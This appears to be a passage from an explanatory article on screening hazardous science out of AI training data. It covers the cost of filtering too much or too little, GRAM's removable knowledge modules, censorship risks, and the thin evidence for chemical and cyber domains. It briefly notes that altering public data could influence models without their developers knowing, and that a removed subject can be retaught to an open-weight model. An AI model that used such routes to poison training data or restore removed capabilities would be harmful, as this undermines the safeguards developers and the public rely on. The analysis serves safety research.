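A company that screens out too much or too little training data may have to retrain the model, which at frontier scale costs far more than correcting a filter. Screening also produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge, which is why Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument". GRAM would reduce this problem, but only for subjects the developer had labelled before training. Changing future training data also doesn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

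Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes a model less useful to legitimate scientists. Developers have an incentive to screen broadly because a missed document can undo some of the benefit, but broad screening removes more ordinary biology. A laboratory could teach an open-weight model the missing subject, much as an attacker could, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after training may work less well than including it from the start.

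Governments could also use these tools for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for removing dangerous science can remove historical events or political viewpoints just as well. Someone who alters public data could even affect models without their developers knowing. These risks are a reason for developers to publish a general description of what they screen out, which would also let outsiders judge whether the screening is too broad.

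Most of the detailed evidence comes from biology or medicine, and neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the experiments with removable weights tested knowledge of chemical weapons. The approach is less suited to cyberattacks, because much of the relevant skill comes from ordinary programming. The researchers trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. Removing the module made those predictions worse, but that is weak evidence of whether the model could still find and exploit a flaw in a program.
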